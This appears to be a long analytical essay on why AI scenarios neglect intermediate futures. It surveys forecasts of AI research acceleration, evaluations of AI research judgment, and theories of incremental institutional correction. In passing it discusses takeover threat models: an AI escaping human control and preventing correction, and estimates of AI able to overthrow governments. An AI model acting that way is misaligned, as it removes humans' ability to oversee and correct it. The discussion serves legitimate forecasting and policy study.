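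Yes-or-no questions also need thresholds, and CFG's are high. One is whether safeguards prevent misuse that causes more than a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or a 3% change in an election result. A long series of smaller attacks would apparently still count as a "yes", which makes slow erosion hard to represent.

CFG also considered using rapid adoption as a separate factor, but decided against it because it thought the number of users would depend heavily on capability, safety and competition. The UK update made a similar assumption. Two-ended axes are common elsewhere. CEPS's *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (2025) used four such axes, including whether AI automates or augments human work, though most jobs will probably see some of both. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030*, by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), is more graded, with four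 possible paths for AI progress.

Grids probably explain less of the gap than one might expect. At least four of the five UK scenarios from 2026 are intermediate futures, because people still run the country in 2030. CFG's plateau scenario is another. These grids tend to exclude particular kinds of intermediate future, especially slow diffusion of strong AI and harm that builds up gradually. They do not affect stand-alone stories such as *AI 2027*.

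### Purpose: scenarios as tests

Planners often leave out moderate futures that they consider quite plausible. GO-Science wanted its first scenarios to be "stretching" so that departments could test policies against them, and it deliberately included no largely benign ones. It also left out new UK government action, since a scenario that already contained a policy response would be of little use for testing one.

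That second choice excludes more intermediate futures than it seems to. Such futures often stay intermediate because people keep correcting problems. For example, a regulator bans a product, a court awards damages, or a ministry pays for retraining. Without those corrections, problems grow until they dominate the scenario. GO-Science said it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

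CFG made one of its cuts for similar reasons. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models for free and no large-scale misuse follows. It omitted this outcome "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the team wanted a manageable number of stories.

The selection can happen again when other people use the scenarios. According to GO-Science, Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set for its own planning. It assumed advanced AI, chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended them to test the health system under more extreme conditions. All three score 4 or 5 for adoption. Unless the department changed those adoption levels, it has not tested its plans against a future where excellent AI is available but the health service can't get hospitals to use it.

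A set of contrasting scenarios can still include intermediate futures. Aaronson and Barak chose extreme cases to make people's assumptions explicit and so improve the debate about risk. They still included three intermediate worlds because they looked for extremes within the range where civilisation continues as well as beyond it.

Purpose is a good explanation for why the middle is missing from planning sets and from works that address a narrow question, such as Critch's taxonomy of ways everyone might die. The remedy is to state the purpose on the front page and add a baseline. For a government, the most useful baseline would be one of its existing scenarios rewritten with ordinary, imperfect policy responses. Officials could then see which problems needed new policies and which the usual corrections would probably contain.

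### Belief: a middle too short or too hard to see past

Some authors, including Kokotajlo and colleagues, leave out a long intermediate period because they don't expect one. If they are right, the shortage of scenarios depicting one matters little.

People who expect a long middle have not written the missing scenarios either. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a prediction only about the "foreseeable future." In an analogy quoted by a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, they say that someone living at the start of the first Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but could not have foreseen electricity or computers. Because they reject the idea of a sudden leap in capability, they expect to have time to think about the next stage when it comes.

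This is reasonable for scholars who distrust long-range prediction, but it leaves the literature with one camp that passes quickly over the middle and another that describes it in general terms without saying how it might end. In *VET*, a framework for classifying public claims about AI, Morris (2026) counts "AI Normalcy", the view that AI is ordinary, as a prevalent narrative alongside Hype, Doom and Denial. That view still has no story as widely read as *AI 2027*.

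Scenario writers' beliefs can also make their choices look like findings. CFG reported in a 2025 press release, *Business as usual AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, that all the scenarios it had examined involved significant transformation. Its own team had chosen those scenarios, so their agreement is not independent evidence. CFG's underlying claim that even existing AI could fundamentally change society may well be correct, and it is compatible with an intermediate future.

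Belief seems to me the best explanation for *AI 2027* and for *Situational Awareness*, and a better grid would not have changed either.

 

The remedy is to ask authors for a second story in which their main assumption fails. Kokotajlo's group might write one in which automated research speeds up progress much less than they expect, and Narayanan and Kapoor might write one in which it speeds up progress a great deal. Members of the two camps have already worked together. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and coauthors from both sides looked for predictions they shared, including that AI could have an economic impact comparable to the internet's while still failing at some routine tasks.

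Outside reviewers can also point out endings that a scenario's writers missed. CFG at first assumed that an AI arms race between the United States and China would lead to acute conflict. Some of its 20 outside experts thought a long, tense standoff was also possible, and CFG added that as a second ending.

### Incentive: who gains from writing about the middle

In *Slopworld 2035*, the blogger titotal argues that people who promote artificial general intelligence write about it because they hope to make money or fear an apocalypse, while someone who doubts AI's capabilities has "not much incentive" to write about it in depth. Quartz similarly argues that a technology that takes decades to pay off won't help companies raise billions this quarter or give them an excuse to skip safety tests to win a race with China.

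An earlier version of the argument was about risk. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, worried that selection was shaping which arguments people discover and pass on, since no community had worked as hard to find counterarguments. But the literature would also be lopsided if the arguments on one side were simply better, so the number of extreme scenarios cannot show which explanation is right.

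Sceptics do write forecasts, though often in a form that few people will remember. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that "nothing particularly scary happens", and mostly lists things that it predicts will not have happened. Its author published it mainly to have the prediction on record, after imagining gloating over it at Christmas 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a much longer piece that attracted plenty of attention, which counts against a simple version of titotal's claim, but it was an essay and not a scenario.

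Of the four explanations, incentive has the weakest evidence. That evidence is mostly plausible remarks about other people's motives, and nobody has compared what sceptics and believers earn from their writing. Intermediate futures are more common in planning sets, whose authors usually get paid whether or not the story is exciting. This supports the explanation only weakly, because planning sets also differ from popular stories in purpose and method.

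An organisation that wants more intermediate scenarios can pay for them, but it should specify the ending as well as the author. Titotal, for example, dismisses most stories of AI doom and set out in *Slopworld 2035* to write about mediocre AI, which designs bad buildings and replaces experts it cannot match. The story nevertheless ends in nuclear war, after an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles. Titotal thinks this outcome very unlikely and wrote the story partly as entertainment, and a catastrophe is an easier way to end a story than more years of mediocre AI. The commission should require that civilisation is still recognisable on the final date, and that the author explain what has kept it that way.

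## How long an intermediate period could last

A scenario that ends with civilisation still recognisable has to explain why nothing more extreme happened first. Kokotajlo and others who expect superintelligence think the intermediate period will be short, because AI will take over AI research. Electricity and computers spread slowly, but neither could improve or install itself, so their example does not rebut this argument.

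### The case for a short middle

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a finding by METR, where Cotra works. Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. Cotra then works out how much AI must be helping the researchers:

1. A model gets better through more training compute and through better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, total progress can double only if algorithms improve more than twice as fast. If compute used to supply between a third and a half of all progress, the figure is 2.5 to 3 times.
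2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and also computers to run experiments on. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in discovery. Cotra uses a cautious range of 2 to 3 times for discovery, which means 4 to 9 times for labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing merely to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for today is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12.

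If better models give researchers a larger boost, and the boost leads to better models, progress compounds. Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But the process could stall, because progress accelerates only while AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

The second part of the objection, about diffusion, comes from the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. A company that adopted computers needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software, and might not have wanted to pay for them. A sufficiently capable AI could do all that work itself. The day after a company signed a contract, the AI would start connecting itself to the company's systems and planning how to train the staff. Alexander thinks this advantage will outweigh every obstacle once AI is superintelligent.

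### Scott Alexander's estimates

Alexander worked on *AI 2027* and expects superintelligence, so these estimates are a fair indication of how long the objectors themselves think an intermediate period could last. AGI here means AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| Event | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | Within 3 years of AGI | Within 10 years | No estimate |
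| AI is plainly smarter than top human geniuses in 90% of fields | Within 1 year of AGI | Within 4 years | Within 10 years |
| AI could produce a century's worth of new technology in a year | Within 2 years of AGI | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | Within 3 years of AGI | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |

Alexander's median estimates are 4 years for AI to surpass human geniuses and 10 years for it to do half of knowledge work. In most of the futures Alexander imagines, firms are therefore still adopting AGI when much stronger AI appears. This is a serious problem for a story in which slow adoption keeps the world familiar.

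Alexander's estimates in the same table imply a substantial chance of a long intermediate period. He gives a 25% chance that AI will take more than ten years to go from AGI to surpassing the best human minds. He also gives an even chance that people could still stop a hostile AI ten years after AGI, and a 25% chance that they could after fifty.

A scenario that begins now also includes the years before AGI. Combining the first and third rows gives about a 67% chance that AI beyond human geniuses is more than ten years away, if the length of the gap after AGI doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If an early AGI always comes with a short gap, as it might if self-improving research caused both, the chance falls to about 55%. Both calculations are rough because they spread probability evenly between the points Alexander gave. Still, Alexander expects AI to transform the world, and in both calculations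 an intermediate period of more than a decade is more likely than not.

Writers can use Alexander's reasons for longer gaps. Alexander attributes almost all of the chance that diffusion takes more than ten years to regulation, but notes that regulation has delayed the robotaxi company Waymo by only about five. Progress beyond AGI might slow because the world runs short of computing capacity from about 2028, or because AI has fewer examples of the best human work to learn from. AI might also beat experts in some respects while failing absurdly in others.

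The table assumes no nuclear war or international pause. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before people lose the ability to stop AI, and thinks a good one could add 20 to 50 years. Governments could therefore deliberately prolong the intermediate period, even if nothing about the technology would prolong it.

### The case for a longer one

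Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capability to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In their example from medicine, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They add that the analysis should not end there, since regulators might accept computer simulations in place of some tests. A scenario that relies on slow trials should therefore explain why nobody sped them up.

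Their second argument is about research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Companies have made models much better at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. This is harder to do when success is vague or slow to confirm, as it is when choosing a new research direction. If people have to keep making such choices, they limit how fast the rest of the research can go.

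Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that self-improving AI could overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, but they acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

The two camps agree on several points about the intermediate period. In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and three *AI 2027* authors published a list of shared predictions. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts, works alone and cooperates at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. During that time, they expect that people whose tasks AI takes over will usually move to other tasks, and that automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone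 built and deployed it within the next decade.

All five expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did when they wrote, with people still doing most jobs. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Writers in either camp could therefore use much the same material for the next few years and differ over what follows.

A year later, some of this agreement looks out of date. The five authors expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, but AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo now thinks it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

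LEAP's panellists expect a much longer wait, though the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey defined AGI more strictly than Alexander does. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times what a person costs. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the expert's median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters' median was 2047.

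The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century. Including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 to about 40% and moves the date by which AGI is as likely as not to the late 2050s. On these figures, the intermediate period could easily outlast most of today's careers. However, the figures deserve somewhat less weight because panellists have underestimated recent progress. The same experts did not expect AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks until about 2030, while superforecasters said 2028.

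### What late 2026 adds

The most important new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

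Depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, the speed-up is from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. In a scenario, ten years of progress at the old pace would take about nine years at a steady 1.1 times, but only about three and a half at 2.9 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case.

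The result still deserves weight because it surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team was among those who had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for dramatically accelerated progress. It based this more on its overall pace and what it expected from future models than on what it had observed in current ones.

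In September, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this trend, in which Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the trend covers only six months, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The tasks that AI takes over first are probably the easiest to hand over, so the last quarter of the work could take much longer than the first.

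#### Judgment in research

Whether AI can take over the rest depends largely on how well it judges which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgment on eight AI research tasks. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard.

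Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then, so they now reach a given result much sooner. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

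Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a newly invented component. None of the human experts' submissions had one either, so the result doesn't clearly show a limit on AI. The tasks may not have called for invention.

In four of the tasks, the researchers withheld the scoring rule, which made the work more like ordinary research. The models' efficiency roughly halved, although four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion. An older model and a newer one lost similar proportions, so the experiment gives no sign that progress is slower on messier work. This is some evidence against a widening gap between scored tasks and ordinary research.

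If the three-month doubling continued and held for real AI research, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model would move its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. They also put their trend into an economic model of self-improving research, where the result depended on whether AI ran the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress sustained itself only under favorable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. A gradual scenario could therefore depend on a fairly modest share of work that companies can't hand over to AI.

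In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reached a less favorable result using a method called shadow evaluation, developed as part of the CRUX project. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time. The agents did all the engineering, including debugging machines and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

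The agents began with sensible ideas, some close to the human authors' own. They dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, based on small tests. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats and continued in the same direction. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models have since surpassed it. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures. Some of the researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, already doubted that AI would soon automate research, though they also reported where their group had been too pessimistic. For example, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

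Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. The length of the intermediate period probably depends mainly on the answer. If a company can keep improving its models by raising scores that a computer can check, agents that write poor papers may still be good enough to speed up progress. If the company regularly needs new ideas, the pace of progress will depend on people for longer.

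Models' judgment also lags in more recent tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest capability results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports gains on checkable tasks and two weak results. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

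This evidence counts heavily against a long intermediate period that depends on AI improving slowly. It counts much less against one in which people still do some of the research, and hardly at all against one in which laws and organisations delay the use of very capable AI, because none of these studies measured the adoption of AI outside AI companies.

### How far forecasters still disagree

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that AI has improved quickly where results are easy to check, and he thinks this rapid progress will carry over to AI research. The CRUX result is a reason to doubt that it will.

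In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) keeps some earlier doubts about models, saying that they lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Patel also thinks the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work is "totally wrong". Even on this view, AI research could change well before most workplaces do.

Kokotajlo thinks the explosion is more likely than not to happen before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil gives that only about a 20% chance, and his median for full automation is 2040. They disagreed less than Patel had expected, and both thought civilisation needs a serious plan either way. At the short end, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence strong enough to overthrow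 the government will arrive within a year, if nobody slows down.

| Forecaster | Source | Estimate | Years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Mowshowitz | One-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Patel | More than 50% for AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 2 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Up to 4 |
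| Scott Alexander | Astral Codex Ten | Median of 2034 for AGI, then 4 years to AI beyond human geniuses | About 12 |
| Ege Erdil | Patel | Median of 2040 for full automation | About 14 |
| Median LEAP expert | Forecasting Research Institute | AGI in 2050, if it comes this century | About 24 |

These estimates differ partly because they concern different events. Full automation requires robots and willing customers as well as capable AI, while a superintelligence could exist in one company's laboratory before most people noticed any change. Alexander and the LEAP panellists gave their estimates before METR's November report, and might give earlier dates now.

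### How to state the length in a scenario

An author can answer the objection in four steps:

1. **Give the dates and the event that ends the period.** "AI surpasses the best human experts" and "AI does half of all knowledge work" may be many years apart, and the world could stay recognisable after either. The scenario should say which change finally makes it unrecognisable, or that none has by its last page.
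2. **Name what holds the period open, and explain why better AI would not remove it.** A shortage of IT staff is a weak choice, because AI could do their work. A law that requires a licensed person to approve each decision is stronger, and so is a treaty or a lasting shortage of chips. A plateau would also work, but the author then has to explain why progress stopped.
3. **Say what would end it early, and what people would see first.** The sign should be something that an outsider could check, such as a new evaluation or a change in the law.
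4. **Compare the length with published estimates.** An author may choose an unlikely length for a good reason, but readers should know that it is unlikely.

For example, a scenario might run from 2027 to 2040. AI companies hand over most experiments to AI, but people still choose the research directions because agents keep settling for weak ideas. Chips are scarce from 2028, and hospitals and courts use AI less than they could because the law holds a named professional responsible for each decision. The period would end early if experts began to accept agents' papers on open questions and METR then found that the speed-up at AI companies had doubled again. An intermediate period at least this long has roughly even odds on Alexander's figures and less than even odds on Kokotajlo's. If either warning sign appeared in 2027, the scenario's author would need to shorten the period or find a stronger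 reason for it to last.

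## How to model institutions that respond slowly and unevenly

The liability law that slows hospitals and courts in the example scenario above would change over thirteen years. Hospitals would ask for exemptions, patients would sue, and legislators would amend the law several times, usually late and only in part. Most intermediate futures depend on corrections like these, so scenario writers need an account of how institutions make them. The best-known account is *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) by Charles Lindblom, an economist at Yale.

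### How muddling through works

Lindblom described two ways to make policy. An official who uses the "root" method plans from first principles, by settling the goals, listing every way to reach them and choosing the best. An official who uses the "branch" method, or muddles through, starts from the policy already in force:

1. The official compares it with a few options that differ from it only slightly.
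2. The official picks one, without first deciding which goals matter most.
3. When errors appear, the official makes another small change to correct them.
4. Meanwhile other officials, firms and pressure groups pursue their own interests, and each adjusts to what the others do.

University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a course page, sets Lindblom's two methods side by side. In simpler words, they differ like this:

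| | Root method | Branch method |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Officials settle them before comparing policies | Officials find out what they value by choosing between policies |
| Options | Every plausible one | A few, all close to current policy |
| Consequences | All the important ones | Some, while officials knowingly neglect others |
| Sign of a good policy | It is the best means to an agreed goal | People agree on it, perhaps for different reasons |
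| Use of theory | Heavy | Light, because the last step guides the next |

Lindblom thought nobody could carry out the root method on a complex problem, even though it sounds more rational. *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (Lindblom, 1961) uses the American federal budget as an example. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages and the committee hearings to many thousands more, so no person or committee could make all the comparisons a full review would need. Dividing the work among committees helps, but someone still has to coordinate them, and each committee develops goals of its own. Officials also disagree about goals. One may want a tax cut for its own sake and another to raise employment, so they can agree on the cut even though they would never agree on a ranking of goals.

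An official who considers only a few consequences will miss some that matter. Lindblom answered that every important interest has a watchdog, so a ministry that forgets how a new port will affect fishermen will soon hear from them. He called this process partisan mutual adjustment, and nobody has to be in charge of it. He later wrote that the resulting policies are "better described as happening than as decided upon." Education Evolving's *Resisting Comprehensive Action* compares the process to a busy sidewalk, where people avoid one another without instructions.

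### Objections, replies and later evidence

Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that muddling through, or adjusting policy in small steps, works only when present policy is broadly satisfactory and neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them change much. Otherwise officials have no sound starting point to adjust, and they can use a theory that favors small steps as an excuse for inertia. AI changes both the problems and the means, so his objection applies fairly strongly to AI policy.

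In 1967, Amitai Etzioni proposed a compromise called mixed scanning. He compared it to a weather satellite with two cameras, one that covers the whole sky roughly and one that examines in detail whatever looks important. A health ministry using it might ask every few years whether its whole approach to AI still made sense, and make small adjustments in between. Etzioni granted that small steps suit democracies under most circumstances, but wrote during the 1970s energy crisis that "to try to muddle through a hurricane is folly."

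In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom replied to his critics that small steps can produce fast change, because a quick series of them can alter more than a rare large reform. For example, ten successive increases of 7% almost double a budget. He also accepted that officials should analyse problems as well as they can, so long as they don't expect the analysis to be complete. Pal points out in *Assessing incrementalism* (2011) that this makes Lindblom's method a hybrid that is hard to distinguish from Etzioni's.

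By 1979 Lindblom had conceded that powerful groups, above all business, kept some large questions, such as the distribution of income, off the agenda. The watchdogs therefore vary greatly in strength, and a scenario should show whose complaints go unheard.

Jonathan Bendor of Stanford University put Lindblom's argument into a mathematical model in 1995. A much simpler calculation shows why fallible people can make progress by muddling, as long as they do somewhat better than chance and try often. Suppose an agency makes one small change at a time, and each change has a 60% chance of improving matters by one step and a 40% chance of making them worse by one step. The average gain is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 steps per attempt, so on average ten attempts bring two steps of progress and forty bring eight.

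In *Incrementalism*, Bendor (2015) concluded that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning had held up well. Lindblom's alternative has almost disappeared as a single method, but in fields such as computer science its parts are thriving: searching close to the current position, adapting repeatedly, and drawing on many minds.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found a different pattern in American policy, which they called punctuated equilibrium. Long periods of near-stability end in sudden large changes. Most yearly changes in a budget line are tiny, but very large ones are more common than a bell curve would predict. Politicians can attend to only a few issues at once, so pressure builds on the others until politicians have to act on one, and then they often overreact. Pal adds that limited knowledge does not always make people cautious. A leader who knows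 little but has to look decisive may well take a large risk.

EBSCO's *Incrementalism* summarises research on American state budgets from 1984 to 2009, which found that a combination of small steps and sudden bursts explained the budgets best. According to *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making*, large departures from existing policy can follow a crisis, a wave of public anger, or long experience with a problem. A fifteen-year scenario should probably include at least one such burst and its cause.

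### When small corrections are enough

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), Morone and Woodhouse asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. Both had worked for Lindblom at Yale, and they found that trial and error had done more good than they expected. Their history of pesticides is a useful model for scenario writers because the corrections were slow and uneven.

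Beekeepers noticed in the 1870s that new pesticide sprays were killing their bees. By the 1890s, government advisers were telling farmers to wait until their trees had finished blossoming before spraying. In 1919, Boston's health department began seizing apples and pears, some with more than twenty times the accepted level of residue. British newspapers took up the story in late 1925, after a family got arsenic poisoning from imported American apples, and Britain threatened to ban American produce. American exporters then cleaned the fruit they sent abroad. Fruit for Americans improved more slowly, because farmers had a strong lobby in Congress. Persuasive evidence against DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. By the 1980s, most Americans were nonetheless safer from pesticides than they had been a generation earlier.

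Morone and Woodhouse also explained why trial and error might fail against environmental threats. An error could be catastrophic or irreversible, its effects might take decades to appear, and there might be too many hazards to watch, with more than 60,000 chemicals in use. Turned around, and with the speed of the problem added, these reasons give four conditions under which muddling through works:

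- people learn of errors quickly;
- they can survive the errors;
- they can reverse their steps, or at least repair the damage;
- the problem does not grow faster than they correct it.

Frequent experiments speed up learning, which helps with ordinary problems, but they are dangerous where one failure could be final. In the earlier calculation, forty attempts brought four times as much progress as ten. If each attempt also carries a 1% risk of a disaster nobody can recover from, the total risk is about 10% over ten attempts and 33% over forty.

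The last condition can be put in numbers too. Suppose a harm doubles every *D* months, and every *L* months an institution removes a fraction *f* of it. Over one cycle the harm is multiplied by 2^(L/D) × (1 − f). It shrinks only if *f* is larger than 1 − 2^(−L/D), which gives these minimum reductions:

| The harm doubles every | Institution acts every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
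|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 16% | 29% | 50% |
| 12 months | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 6 months | 50% | 75% | 94% |

If a harm doubles every year, a regulator that halves it once a year holds it steady. If the harm instead doubles every six months, an equally effective regulator still leaves it twice as large each year. Real harms rarely grow so smoothly, but writers can use this calculation to spot a scenario in which modest annual reforms implausibly contain a rapidly growing problem.

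### How advanced AI fares

People who trust institutions to adapt can point to quick feedback. Developers can record failures as they happen, and with more than a billion users, someone usually complains soon after a product fails. Technology Liberation Front's *How much precaution is wise* (2019) argues that "soft law", such as official guidance and agreed best practices, suits fast-moving technologies better than formal regulation does. An agency can revise its guidance without waiting for a legislature.

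Some effects of AI take years to notice. A law firm may not discover that its junior lawyers have learned too little until it needs to promote them. Companies may also hold the best evidence of these effects, as Anthropic does about the acceleration of its own research. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies manage risks better when they understand what causes the harm, even if the technology is new. Regulators can therefore deal with a wrong drug dose from a medical AI much more easily than with a gradual change in what people believe.

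Governments and courts have so far survived errors with AI and been able to respond to them. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 was also survivable. It exposed bad management and faulty design, but people within fifty miles received an average dose of less than 1% of a year's natural radiation, and the industry could learn from it. Kokotajlo and others who fear a loss of control think AI could cause an accident that leaves no chance to respond, because a superintelligence that had escaped human control would prevent any second attempt. Technology Liberation Front argues that flexible governance can handle even many "existential risk" scenarios, although it accepts that some technologies, such as genetic editing, will need controls in advance.

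Morone and Woodhouse describe a middle course between waiting for errors and planning everything. They found five elements in the American system: protect against the worst outcomes, err on the side of caution, test in advance, set priorities, and learn from experience. Advance testing matters most for AI, because some of the errors can happen in a laboratory, where they do no harm. A writer whose scenario relies on advance testing should specify who runs the tests and what happens when a model passes them and then fails in use.

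Some steps are easier to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Lindblom's example of a reversible decision was a traffic engineer making a street one-way. As Pal observes, even small decisions gain supporters who will fight to keep them, and reversal gets harder as the decisions accumulate. A hospital that replaces its medical secretaries with AI could go back after a month, but after ten years it would have to train a new staff from scratch. Even then, it might repair the harm in other ways, such as paying people to check the AI's letters.

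The sharpest disagreement is over whether institutions can keep up with AI. Well before ChatGPT, Rejeski described concern about a growing mismatch between the speed of technology and that of government, and listed obstacles such as developments too new to predict and problems that receive too little funding. AI's recent acceleration makes the mismatch worse. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favor resilience, or making society better able to absorb shocks, argue that AI spreads slowly enough to give institutions time to respond. Their argument works for problems that grow with use, such as bad medical advice or unfair hiring, but less well for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because a single user may be enough to cause the harm.

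An author should therefore decide problem by problem whether muddling through is plausible. In the same scenario, schools might handle AI homework through ten years of small corrections, but nobody could safely handle engineered diseases that way. Muddling through also requires institutions to keep enough power to make corrections, and they could gradually lose that power.

### How long recent responses took

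Several institutions responded to AI in 2026, at very different speeds.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, was among the quickest to respond. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee said AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited authors to five submissions each, made submissions public under their authors' names, and asked for a video of an author explaining each paper. The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions, but by November the public list for 2027 had 1,665. The new rules may have prevented a larger increase, but they did not solve the problem of volume.

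American consumer-protection authorities have acted against AI companies under existing law, but have not yet obtained a remedy. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14 (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI that summer, confirmed in mid-October that it had issued subpoenas, and later that month demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

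International agreement took much longer. On November 21, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Nine days later, an internal Pentagon memo set October 1, 2027 as the target for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating, more than a year before the experts' deadline.

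Institutions responded much faster to the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026. On December 2, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer encryption standards. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government first, and they withheld their methods and moved up their own switch to the first half of 2027.

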